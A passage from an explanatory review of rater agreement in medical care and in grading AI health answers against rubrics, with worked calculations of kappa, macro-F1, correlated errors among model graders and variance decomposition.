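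Researchers can also look for contradictions within the ratings, such as judging revascularisation appropriate for a patient with a negative stress test but inappropriate for the same patient with a positive one. A Spanish panel in 1996 had about 90 possible contradictions among some 2,000 scenarios. Most were borderline cases in which a small shift by one or two members would have changed the verdict. The panel met again and unanimously changed some of these verdicts, nearly always towards "appropriate". The changes made the criteria more coherent but reduced the amount of overuse they could detect.

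### From a patient's record to a scenario

The kappas between panels measure agreement about written scenarios. To judge a real decision, someone must first read the patient's record and work out which scenario applies, which brings back some of the problems of record review.

In the Spanish study of revascularisation, staff collected more than 200 items from each record, and a computer program reduced them to the 12 variables that defined a scenario. If two people reading the same record agree on each variable 97% of the time, and disagreements on different variables are independent, they will agree on all 12 for only 0.97¹², or 69%, of patients. Their final verdicts will match more often, because neighbouring scenarios often have the same verdict. Mistakes matter when they move a patient across a boundary, such as from optimal to less than optimal drug treatment.

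Fitch and colleagues recommend having two people extract the data from a sample of the records, perhaps 5%, to measure how well they agree. In the Spanish study, 42 people read 4,000 records at 30 centres, so a 5% sample would be 200 records. A researcher who reports only the agreement between panels leaves out the error that comes from extracting the data.

Many records also lack the necessary information. An American study found that records were adequate for judging coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, but a Swiss study of back surgery found that they contained too little information to classify the patients. The Spanish researchers could classify most of their patients, but they sometimes had to make assumptions about missing data. They always chose the assumption that made the procedure look more appropriate, so they probably underestimated overuse. Missing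 records can also lead to underestimates if hospitals are more likely to lose the records of patients who should not have had the procedure.

Poor notes can also bias the result in the other direction. Under one set of American criteria, hysterectomy for unexplained bleeding is inappropriate if nobody first took a sample from the lining of the womb. The operation may still be right for the patient once a doctor has done the test. If the doctor took the sample but the record does not mention it, a sound decision will count as overuse.

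Some patients fit no scenario. Early lists were meant to cover almost everyone who might be considered for the procedure, but many later ones include only scenarios known to be common. This keeps the list short enough to rate but leaves out the unusual patients whose care is hardest to judge. If researchers drop these patients from the analysis, the resulting agreement applies only to the remaining patients.

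A patient can also match a scenario but differ from it in a way that matters. She may be unwilling to accept the risk of surgery, or have another illness that the scenario's variables don't cover. Her hospital may have an exceptionally good surgeon, whereas the panel assumed an average one. Fitch and colleagues would let doctors depart from the criteria as long as they explain why. A reviewer then has to judge whether the explanation is good enough, which requires implicit review.

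### Recent panels and language models

Doctors continue to use the method. *ESSKA consensus initiative* describes its use by European knee surgeons for questions such as when to repeat an operation on a torn ligament. *Urinary Retention Evaluation and Catheterization Algorithm for Adult Inpatients* reports how researchers used it to develop guidance on catheters, and recommends it for questions that have too little high-quality evidence. Researchers most need a panel for those questions, but the results for hysterectomy suggest that a second panel is also most likely to disagree with the first on them.

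Researchers have begun to use language models in place of experts in related methods. The pilot study *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* repeated a Delphi study about the future of AI in pathology. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Three older models each answered 180 questions five times, and every model reached consensus on more of the questions than the human experts had. However, five answers from one model are not independent opinions, and they can agree because the model repeats the same mistake.

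Using different models solves only part of the problem. *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications* tested whether 11 models agreed with 31 statements by an international panel of experts. Because several of the models share designs or training data, the study did not treat them as 11 independent samples. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of c, then k raters reduce noise only as much as k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent raters would. If c is 0.5, 11 models reduce noise only as much as 11 / 6 independent ones, which is fewer than two. The formula also applies to human panels, such as nine surgeons who trained under the same professor.

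Expert panels may agree much less when they judge real cases than Shekelle's panels did when they judged written scenarios. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), expert panels scored diagnoses of hospital patients, and other human panels scored 30 of the cases again. The correlations and weighted kappas between the two sets of human scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.41. A jury of language models came closer to the first panels' scores on every dimension than the second panels did. The human figures are imprecise because they come from only 30 cases, and the jury's closeness to the first panels does not show that either set of scores was right.

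## Double grading of AI answers against rubrics

Grading AI answers against a rubric is a form of explicit review. Experts write criteria for each question, and a grader, either a person or another AI model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. In double grading, two graders do this independently for the same answer. Many medical benchmarks follow HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation.

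### From verdicts to a score

Each HealthBench criterion carries points, which are positive for something the answer should contain and negative for an error or a safety risk. The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria met, divided by the largest possible sum of positive points. Suppose a user describes severe chest pain, and the rubric has these four invented criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Grader A | Grader B |
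|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +9 | met | met |
| Tells the user not to drive | +6 | met | met |
| Asks about other symptoms | +5 | not met | not met |
| Gives false reassurance | −8 | not met | met |

The answer mentioned that most chest pain is harmless before it advised calling an ambulance, and graders A and B disagree about whether that was false reassurance. They agree on the other three verdicts, but A's score is 15 / 20 = 0.75 and B's is 7 / 20 = 0.35.

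Reviewers often differ when they grade the same AI answer against a rubric. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese health care, with about 13 criteria for each. When two physicians graded the same answer, their scores differed by 0.235 on average. The 18 AI models had average scores between 0.285 and 0.627, so the average difference between physicians was about two thirds of the gap between the worst model and the best. Averaging over 79 conversations makes a model's score much more stable, but training on rubric scores uses the scores of single answers.

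If all the criteria had counted equally and the physicians had disagreed independently on each, their scores would have differed by about 0.11. The actual difference was larger, partly because of unequal points and penalties. The rest of the gap may come from physicians grading a whole answer generously or strictly, so their disagreements on several criteria push the score in the same direction.

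A longer rubric does not always give a more reliable score. Suppose each verdict has a reliability of 0.5. If an answer that meets one criterion is no more likely to meet the others, each added criterion adds as much noise as information, and the total score also has a reliability of 0.5. If good answers tend to meet many criteria, so that the true verdicts have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the total of 13 equally weighted criteria has a reliability of 0.69.

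### Macro-F1 and the kappa for HealthBench

HealthBench checks its model grader with macro-F1, and several later benchmarks copied this method. The F1 score for "met" equals the specific agreement for positive verdicts, which is roughly the chance that one grader calls a criterion met when the other does. Macro-F1 averages this score with the F1 score for "not met".

When both graders say "met" equally often, macro-F1 converts exactly into kappa. Let p be the share of criteria they call met and d the share on which they disagree. The two F1 scores are 1 − d/(2p) and 1 − d/(2(1 − p)), and their average is 1 − d/(4p(1 − p)). Chance disagreement is 2p(1 − p), so kappa is 1 − d/(2p(1 − p)). Therefore

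kappa = 2 × macro-F1 − 1

A macro-F1 of 0.75 corresponds to a kappa of only 0.50. The duplicate reviews in New York had a macro-F1 of about 0.80 for adverse events and 0.62 for negligence.

Kappa for HealthBench's physicians can be estimated from how often they say "met" and how often two of them disagree. If those rates are 77% and 22% in the pooled data, chance disagreement is 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354, and kappa is 1 − 0.22 / 0.354, or about 0.38. Both rates are assumed, and small changes in them matter. Kappa would be 0.44 if the physicians disagreed on 20% of verdicts, and 0.29 if they disagreed on 25%.

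A kappa of 0.38 is in the lower part of the range for record review, which runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. It falls between the figures for negligence in New York (0.24) and avoidable deaths in England (0.45). This suggests that these physicians, even with written criteria, did not agree much more than reviewers who had to judge a whole hospital stay.

Pooling criteria also makes agreement look higher than it is within a single criterion. Answers meet some criteria far more often than others, and the pooled figure counts this difference as agreement between graders. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that 15.8% of the variance in verdicts came from which criterion the physician was grading. Removing that share from the 0.38 leaves about 0.26 for agreement on which answers meet a given criterion.

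### Physicians who graded the same answers

Several newer benchmarks measure this agreement directly. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians who had not written the criteria for a case judged whether an AI answer met each one. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, for a kappa of 0.51. They were reviewing the wording of the criteria in the same session, so they might have agreed more often on a finished rubric.

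Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) collected real questions from people with pancreatic cancer and their families for *PanCanBench*. Two oncology fellows (doctors training as cancer specialists) graded answers to 40 of the questions. Their kappa on 424 criteria was 0.518, and their F1 score was 0.855. The F1 appears to be for "met" alone, since a macro-F1 of 0.855 would have meant a kappa of about 0.71. If so, the two figures together imply that the fellows judged about 70% of the criteria met and disagreed on about 20%.

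The largest comparison is in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 unweighted criteria per case. Two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, each graded the answers of 11 AI models to 250 cases, which gave 82,500 pairs of verdicts. The mean macro-F1 between the groups was 0.772, or a kappa of about 0.54. Both groups included a few people who checked the others' work, so agreement between unchecked physicians might be lower.

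Physicians had a simpler task in a German study, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026). Ten physicians saw 200 examination-style questions, each with a reference answer and five AI answers. They decided whether each AI answer was correct, without any joint calibration. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612.

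Two studies found much better agreement. In *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), two physicians graded 292 criteria from 50 cases, with a macro-F1 of 0.89. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians each made 1,296 judgments about one model's interpretations of laboratory reports. Their mean macro-F1 was 0.904 and their mean kappa 0.810, but these figures compare each physician with a consensus of others.

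| Study | Verdicts | Published agreement | Estimated kappa between two physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hisada and colleagues | 911 | kappa 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Zhao, Damle and colleagues | 424 | kappa 0.518 | 0.52 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 82,500 | macro-F1 0.772 | 0.54 |
| Philipp and colleagues | 1,000 answers | kappa 0.612 | 0.61 |
| Zhao, Yang and colleagues | 1,296 | kappa 0.810, against a consensus | about 0.70 |
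| Yan and colleagues | 292 | macro-F1 0.89 | 0.78 |

### Why the results differ

The comparison with a consensus explains part of the gap. Zhao, Yang and colleagues compared each physician with the verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. A consensus is less noisy than one person's verdict, so it is easier to agree with. If all the physicians were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, the published figures imply a kappa of about 0.70 between any two of them. The German data show the same effect directly, with kappa rising from 0.612 to 0.709 when the comparison was with the consensus of the other physicians.

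Agreement also depends on what the criterion covers. In the laboratory benchmark, physicians had a macro-F1 of 0.962 on whether the answer contained the right calculation, such as a liver scarring score worked out from the test results. On whether the answer had applied the right medical evidence to the patient, their macro-F1 was 0.801, and the three physicians' kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. For recommendations about what to do next, their macro-F1 was 0.809. Unlike a calculation, a recommendation can be partly right, or right but too vague to use.

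The rubrics in this benchmark were unusually strict about form. Each criterion described a single behaviour and, if it made a medical claim, was linked to a specific passage in a guideline or other source. The physicians who wrote the criteria also distinguished between phrases such as "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of", so the grader had less to interpret. Careful editing does not always produce high agreement, however. In *PanCanBench*, an AI model rewrote the rubrics on which two AI graders differed by more than 20 points out of 100, but agreement between the two fellows was still only 0.518.

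Some answers are harder to grade than others. In *ClinConsensus*, the macro-F1 between the two physician groups ranged from 0.706 for one AI model's answers to 0.837 for another's (kappas of about 0.41 and 0.67), even though the cases and criteria were the same. Zheng and colleagues found that the graders often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which drugs to avoid. One physician may give credit for what the answer implies, while another requires it to be stated.

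Kappa also depends on how often answers meet the criteria. The Japanese physicians' figures imply that they judged about half of the criteria met. If they had disagreed just as often but judged 77% met, their kappa would have been 0.31 instead of 0.51. Much of the gap between their kappa and the estimate for HealthBench therefore comes from the difference in the share of criteria judged met. Agreement in *LiveMedBench* was high even when measured by kappa, but it came from a single pair of physicians judging 292 criteria, so it is weak evidence about physicians in general.

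Agreement between graders also doesn't show that a criterion is good. One conversation in *JHealthBench-L* came from Brazil, and a direct translation of its rubric awarded 9 points for telling a user with chest pain to call the Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 AI answers met that criterion, and graders could agree perfectly on this. After physicians substituted the Japanese emergency number, 48 of the 54 answers met it. Hisada and colleagues also found mistakes in the original rubrics, including an 8-point penalty for good first-aid advice and a rubric that both rewarded and penalised stopping the same drug.

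### Model graders compared with physicians

Having physicians grade every answer is too expensive, so developers usually have another AI model do it. They then check whether the model agrees with physicians as well as physicians agree with each other.

In *PanCanBench*, the model grader agreed with the two fellows about as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.528 compared with 0.518 between the fellows. In *JHealthBench-L*, all nine model graders had higher macro-F1 scores (0.795 to 0.851) than the physicians (0.756). But that comparison favours the models, because *JHealthBench-L* compared them with a reference set in which physicians had settled their disagreements, and compared the physicians with each other. Two equally accurate physicians with a kappa of 0.51 between them would each have a kappa of about √0.51 = 0.71 with a perfect reference. The best model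 grader had a kappa of 0.70 with the reference set, so it was about as accurate as one physician.

*ClinConsensus* shows that a model grader can agree with physicians more than they agree with each other, so agreement between two physicians is not the upper limit that Yan and colleagues take it to be. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on physicians' verdicts. Its average macro-F1 with the two physician groups was 0.826, compared with 0.772 between the groups. A model trained on many physicians' verdicts can learn their common view without the noise in any one physician's verdicts. By the same square-root calculation, a grader that matched this common view perfectly would score about 0.87 against individual physicians.

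Model graders can also be stricter overall than physicians. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 judged 36.9% of criteria met, while the two physician groups judged 51.0% and 54.3% met. Such strictness changes every AI model's score but affects their order less. When Zheng and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1 with the grader trained on physicians' verdicts, four of the top five AI models stayed in the top five, but only two of the top three stayed in the top three.

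A model can give an overall score without a rubric, as in implicit review. Yan and colleagues compared grading with and without a rubric on 50 cases. Scores from a model with a rubric had a correlation of 0.54 with the physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for overall scores from a model without one. With so few cases, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.31 to 0.71 and −0.02 to 0.50, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The physicians had graded with the same rubric, which favoured the model that used it.

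A model grader can agree well with physicians on average and still favour answers from its own model family or rarely express uncertainty. In the German study, four of the five models that graded their own answers rated them more favourably than models from other families did. In five of six comparisons, graders from the same family as the model that wrote the answer were also more generous. The physicians declined to judge more often when they found a question difficult, but seven of the nine model graders declined in at most 0.51% of cases.

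### Agreement about answers to the same question

The studies above pool verdicts from many questions, including easy ones that most models answer well and hard ones that most answer badly, so part of the measured agreement comes from graders agreeing on which questions are hard. Training on rubric scores often depends on comparing answers to the same question. In a common method, the AI model writes several answers to a question, and the training rewards those that score above the group's average. Subtracting the average removes the effect of the question's difficulty, which is the same for all the answers.

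Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, with a variance of 225 between questions, 75 between answers to the same question, and 100 from noise in each score. The ICC is 300 / 400 = 0.75 across all answers, but 75 / 175 = 0.43 among answers to the same question. A developer who reported the 0.75 would greatly overstate how reliably the scores distinguish answers to the same question.

Having the same grader score the whole group also removes some noise. A physician who is strict about one question takes points off every answer to it, which doesn't change how the answers rank. Noise that differs from answer to answer remains, and so do disagreements about which qualities matter most.

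In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied an AI system that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes, and measured agreement within each case. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians independently wrote weighted rubrics. Seven versions of the system each produced ten notes per case, and an AI model scored every note with both rubrics. The researchers then compared how the two rubrics ranked the ten notes.

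They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of notes in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For the first four versions, the median tau between the clinicians' rubrics was 0.47 to 0.57. Ten notes form 45 pairs, so, ignoring ties, 33 to 35 pairs were in the same order under both rubrics, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from unrelated rankings.

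For the last three versions, the median tau fell to 0.38 to 0.43, or about 31 or 32 pairs. The notes had improved, with median scores rising from about 84% to 95%, and at least a quarter of the notes now scored 100%. Shah and colleagues attribute the fall to this narrower spread of scores, since notes nearly equal in quality are harder to rank. This drop in agreement resembles the low reliability of preventability ratings when nearly all the deaths look unavoidable. In training, the problem gets worse as the AI model improves, because more of the differences between its answers are too small for graders to agree on.

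Almost none of this disagreement came from the scoring. When the model scored the same note again with the same rubric, the median difference was zero. The clinicians' rubrics ranked the notes differently because the clinicians had asked for different things or weighted them differently. Studies in which two people grade with one finished rubric don't measure this source of disagreement. Its size here may be an underestimate, because every rubric had to include criteria on completeness and repetition, and some clinicians started from a ready-made draft.

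A clinician's rubric also had to pass a test before the researchers used it. The clinician picked the best and worst of three to five notes, and the best had to score higher than the worst under the rubric in all three runs. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. The test ensures that a rubric reflects its author's preference, but it doesn't make two clinicians' preferences more alike.

Rubrics written by an AI model cost about $0.02 each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. The median tau between a model's rubric and a clinician's was 0.34 to 0.44 for the early versions and 0.42 to 0.46 for the later ones. The later values equalled or exceeded the tau between two clinicians, which suggests that a model's rubric can rank good notes about as well as another clinician's would. But Shah and colleagues point out that two rubrics can produce the same ranking while emphasising different things.

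### Rubrics for answers and judgments of decisions

Most of these rubrics grade what an answer contains. Shah and colleagues deliberately limited theirs to whether a note accurately recorded the appointment, so an accurate note of a bad decision should score well. In the laboratory benchmark, an answer could reach the right conclusion about a patient and still lose points because it did not name a guideline. When Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of the *ClinConsensus* cases, other physicians judged that the answers met only 34% of the criteria. The physicians who answered may have left out things they considered obvious or unnecessary, and a short answer can still contain a sound decision.

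Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria. When Zhao, Yang and colleagues told two AI models to write concise or detailed answers, scores rose by about 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. Some of the added text may have been useful, but even if it wasn't, two graders would still agree that the criteria were met.

Answers can also contain errors that no criterion covers. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score in *PanCanBench* but made factual errors more often than OpenAI's other models. Another model described a chemotherapy drug as a targeted therapy, a different kind of cancer treatment. *PanCanBench* needed a separate check for false statements because the rubrics could not list every possible mistake.

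The same difficulty arises in law and finance. *PRBench* (2025) has more than 1,100 tasks in these fields, for which experts wrote over 19,000 criteria, or about 17 per task. AI models often reached their conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning, so a grader has to judge the reasoning as well as the conclusion. This is closer to judging a decision than checking medical facts is, so agreement among physicians on those facts is a poor guide to how well lawyers would agree about reasoning.

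The closest evidence on soundness in the rubric studies comes from the criteria that require judgment. Physicians' kappas for applying evidence to a patient were as low as 0.48, even though they were measured against a consensus and the criterion was in writing. In the German study, ten physicians had a kappa of 0.612 on whether answers were correct, but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.208 when they rated each question as easy, medium or hard. Like soundness, difficulty is an overall impression with no reference answer to check against.

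For judgments of a whole decision, record review is still the better guide, with reliabilities from 0.14 to 0.52 for a single reviewer.

### Averaging graders who make the same mistakes

Averaging several graders helps less when their errors are correlated, as they were for two model graders from different developers in *JHealthBench-L*. The two had macro-F1 scores of 0.851 and 0.846 against the physicians' reference verdicts. Since about half the criteria were met, each was wrong on roughly 15% of verdicts. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 74% of verdicts, for a kappa of about 0.49. They actually agreed on 86.0%, for a kappa of 0.72.

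These figures imply a correlation of about 0.46 between the two models' errors. The estimate is rough because the two comparisons used different sets of answers, and some of the models' shared "errors" may be mistakes in the physicians' reference. At that correlation, five model graders reduce noise only as much as 1.8 independent graders would, and adding more model graders can't raise that equivalent above about 2.2.

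Agreement between the models alone would mislead a developer about how well they agree with the physicians. With a kappa of 0.72 between models, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.93 for the average of five graders. That is a fair estimate of how closely this average would match the average of five similar models, but not of how closely it would match the physicians' view.

Running the same model repeatedly helps even less. When Hisada and colleagues had their main grader judge the same answers by the same criteria again, 7.3% of its verdicts changed. Averaging many runs would remove this inconsistency, but not the mistakes the model makes every time.

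The table's projection for rubric grades assumes a single-grader reliability of 0.5 to 0.7 for atomic factual criteria, such as whether the answer names the right emergency number. That range covers most of the kappas between two physicians. For overall judgments of whether a decision was sound, the projection assumes 0.2 to 0.5, based mainly on record review. The last column also assumes that a model grader is as reliable as one expert and that the models' errors correlate at 0.46.

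| What the grader judges | One grader | Three independent experts | Five independent experts | Five model graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic factual criteria | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.75 to 0.88 | 0.83 to 0.92 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| Overall soundness of a decision | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.43 to 0.75 | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.31 to 0.64 |

Nobody has measured the agreement in the second row for AI decisions. Both rows describe agreement across different questions, so agreement on answers to the same question could be considerably lower, especially once most of the answers are good.

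Under these assumptions, a developer who already has five model graders would gain more from one physician than from five more models. If a single grader has a reliability of 0.5, the combined grade has a reliability of 0.64 with five models and 0.66 with ten. Adding one physician to the five models would raise it to about 0.73, provided the physician's mistakes are unrelated to the models' and the physician's verdict is weighted optimally.

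## Variance studies that separate ambiguous cases from unreliable raters

When two graders give different verdicts on the same answer, one of them may have made a mistake, or careful experts may differ about that answer. Retraining the graders helps only in the first situation. Researchers cannot use a kappa or an ICC to distinguish these situations, so they have to collect ratings in a way that lets them separate the two sources of disagreement.

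### Three kinds of noise, and ambiguity

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein set out the usual terms in their 2021 book *Noise*. Level noise comes from some raters being stricter overall than others. Pattern noise comes from raters reacting differently to particular cases. For example, a cardiologist may be harsh about missed heart failure and forgiving about missed infections, yet give the same average score as other raters. Occasion noise occurs when the same rater judges the same case differently on another day, perhaps because of tiredness or time pressure.

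The book counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise and calls the rest stable pattern noise. According to *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a summary for cancer doctors, the squares add up:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Each square is a variance, like the components in the analyses of preventable deaths.

Pattern noise is hard to predict from a rater's background. *Who and What?* (2026) found that differences in how people labelled texts often came more from individual reactions to certain items than from the raters' characteristics or the items alone. Te similarly found that clinicians' attitudes did not explain their disagreements.

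A case is ambiguous if raters who have all the facts, understand the question in the same way and make no slips still reach different verdicts for good reasons. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that developers should keep such differences in their data and not reduce them to one label. But ambiguity looks like stable pattern noise in a table of ratings, since both appear as lasting differences between raters over a particular case, so researchers need the raters' reasons to tell them apart. Ambiguity can also add to occasion noise, because a rater who finds two verdicts almost equally convincing can easily switch between them.

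### What each design can identify

| Design | What it identifies | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed raters: everyone rates the same cases | Level noise | Pattern noise, occasion noise and ambiguity |
| Repeat ratings by the same rater | Occasion noise | Stable pattern noise and ambiguity |
| Many raters per case | Which cases divide raters, and how evenly | The reason for the division |

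If each rater sees different cases, a strict rater looks the same as an ordinary rater who received poor cases. A crossed design, in which every rater scores every case, can tell them apart. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), AI models from seven providers scored the same call transcripts on several qualities. On average, differences between calls accounted for only 34.4% of the variance in scores, although the share was 74% for sentiment.

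Measured agreement can also vary widely with who the raters are. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), raters looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches under the same guidelines, and the paper attributes most of this range to who was on the team.

Repeat ratings measure occasion noise directly. Two ratings of one case by different raters share only the case, while two by the same rater also share that rater's strictness and stable opinions. Occasion noise is therefore 1 minus the same-rater correlation, and stable disagreement is the same-rater correlation minus the correlation between raters. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five people scored 60 images a second time. The average rank correlation was 0.788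 between one person's two sets of scores and 0.673 between different people's. If these correlations are treated as rough shares of variance, 67% comes from real differences between images, 21% from occasion noise and 12% from stable pattern noise. These shares exclude level noise, the differences in raters' overall strictness, because rank correlations ignore it.

Surgeons have also reversed their own recommendations. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey by Rutkow that presented surgeons with the same cases at different times. At least 20% of the answers changed on 12 of the 19 test cases. But the surgeons were not answering at random. On eight of the cases, fewer than 70% of the surgeons gave the same answer. If they had no stable opinions, at least 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the answers to each of these eight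 cases would have changed, but more than 40% changed on only one case.

Without repeat ratings, the timing of disagreements can help show whether they come from ambiguous cases or unreliable raters. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), people labelled political texts in Setswana, and kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over successive batches. Confusion between "negative" and "neutral" was common throughout, which the paper attributes to indirect language that could be read either way. In the later batches, confusion rose between all the labels, which suggests that raters had stopped paying attention.

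Two raters per case are too few to identify an ambiguous case. They will agree half the time even when experts would divide evenly on the answer. When the answer is clear but each rater has a 10% chance of a slip, they will disagree 18% of the time. Unanimous labels don't guarantee that a case is clear, since *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) found systematic variation among new raters on items whose original labels had been unanimous.

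### Reviews of chronic and acute care

Reliability can also be low because the cases differ little, as may have happened in the Canadian study of hospital deaths. In *Profiling Quality of Care* (Hofer, Asch and colleagues, 2004), 12 physicians completed 496 structured implicit reviews of 70 veterans' records. They rated a year of care for up to four conditions per patient, from 1 (very good) to 6 (very poor). The published variances show why reliability differed between conditions.

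| Condition | Between patients | Between reviewers | Noise | Single-review reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Diabetes | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| COPD | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Acute conditions | 0.26 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 0.16 |

Reviewers disagreed slightly less about COPD than about diabetes, with reviewer and noise variances adding up to 0.84 for COPD and 1.03 for diabetes. Reliability was lower for COPD because the patients' average ratings differed less. If those averages had varied as much as they did for diabetes, reliability for COPD would have been 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.84), or 0.51.

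Acute care had less variation between patients than diabetes care, and more noise. If it had the same variation between patients as diabetes care, its reliability would rise from 0.16 to 0.39. Reducing its reviewer variance and noise to the levels in diabetes care would raise its reliability only to 0.20. Hofer and colleagues are therefore right that acute care's reliability was lower mainly because there was less variation between patients.

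The variances fit the explanation that doctors have better evidence on how to treat diabetes and hypertension, but do not prove it. Diabetes care may actually have varied more in quality. Reviewers may also have given COPD care middling scores because they were unsure what good care required, which would reduce both the noise and the differences between patients. COPD did have the smallest total variance of the four conditions.

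The remedy depends on which variance component is large. Fully correcting for each reviewer's strictness would raise reliability from 0.26 to 0.38 for COPD, but only from 0.16 to 0.20 for acute care. A single score for all of a patient's care would also have hidden differences between conditions. In *Profiling quality of care*, the quality of diabetes care correlated at 0.77 with that of hypertension care in the same patient, but at only 0.11 with that of COPD care.

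### Breast biopsies read twice

Hofer and colleagues' model could not separate occasion noise from stable pattern noise. Researchers studying breast biopsies could, because they had 49 American pathologists each read 60 slides twice, at least nine months apart. The pathologists classified each slide as invasive cancer, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer) or benign tissue without atypia.

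| Diagnosis | Agreement of one pathologist's two readings | Agreement between pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

For atypia, different pathologists disagreed 57% of the time, and pathologists disagreed with their own earlier reading 47% of the time, so about four fifths of the disagreement would have remained if the same pathologist had given both opinions. For the other diagnoses, 70% to 76% would have remained.

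The same pathologists were consistent about invasive cancer, so their disagreement about atypia doesn't show that they were careless. Atypia lies between benign tissue and cancer on a continuous scale, and a small change in how someone sees a slide can change the diagnosis. Retraining a few inconsistent pathologists would not solve the problem, because nearly all of them have trouble with this kind of slide.

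In a related study, 115 pathologists matched an expert panel's diagnosis on 75.3% of readings overall and on 48% for atypia. The overall figure is low partly because the researchers included many difficult slides, and 30% of the slides showed atypia. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports that in an ordinary mix of biopsies, the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses.

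Pathologists can be highly consistent when they apply a numerical cut-off. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, trained pathologists judged whether the level of a protein in tumour samples was above 1% and whether it was above 50%. When they judged the samples again, they repeated their own verdicts 95.9% of the time for the 1% cut-off and 91.4% of the time for the 50% cut-off. However, there were only 15 samples, and the pathologists might have remembered them when they repeated the judgements on the second day of the assessment.

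### Where physicians disagree in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas applied the same approach to the grading of AI answers. They analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Their model divides the variance in "met" and "not met" verdicts among the physician, the criterion and a residual.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
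| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the physician share as level noise and the residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise. The first interpretation is sound. The physicians were about equally strict, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The second interpretation is wrong because the model has no term for the individual case. Even if all the physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't, the difference between the answers is still part of the residual.

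The rate at which two physicians disagreed about the same case gives an estimate of the size of this error. If a share p of physicians would say "met", their verdicts have variance p(1 − p) and two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the noise variance is half the disagreement rate. Pairs disagreed at an average rate of 0.220, which puts the noise variance at about 0.110. Level noise accounts for 0.004 of this, and the remaining 0.106 is part of the residual. The other 0.042, or 28% of the residual, must be real differences between answers.

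| Source | Published share | Share after separating the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's strictness | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Real differences between answers | in the residual | 23.2% |
| Pattern noise, occasion noise and ambiguity | 81.8%, with the answers | 58.5% |

The signal may be larger. Borgohain and Mariathas mention that adding a term for how each physician reads each criterion halves the criterion's share of the variance and leaves the residual unchanged. If the new term accounts for the other half, about 8% of all the variance comes from physicians who consistently differ in how they read the same criterion. Less of the noise would then be in the residual, and about 38% of the residual would be signal. Clearer wording could reduce disagreement about what a criterion means.

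More than half of the variance is still noise or ambiguity, and the data can't separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice and 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could account for 20 to 40% of the residual, but that is a guess based on biopsy readings of atypia, a very different task.

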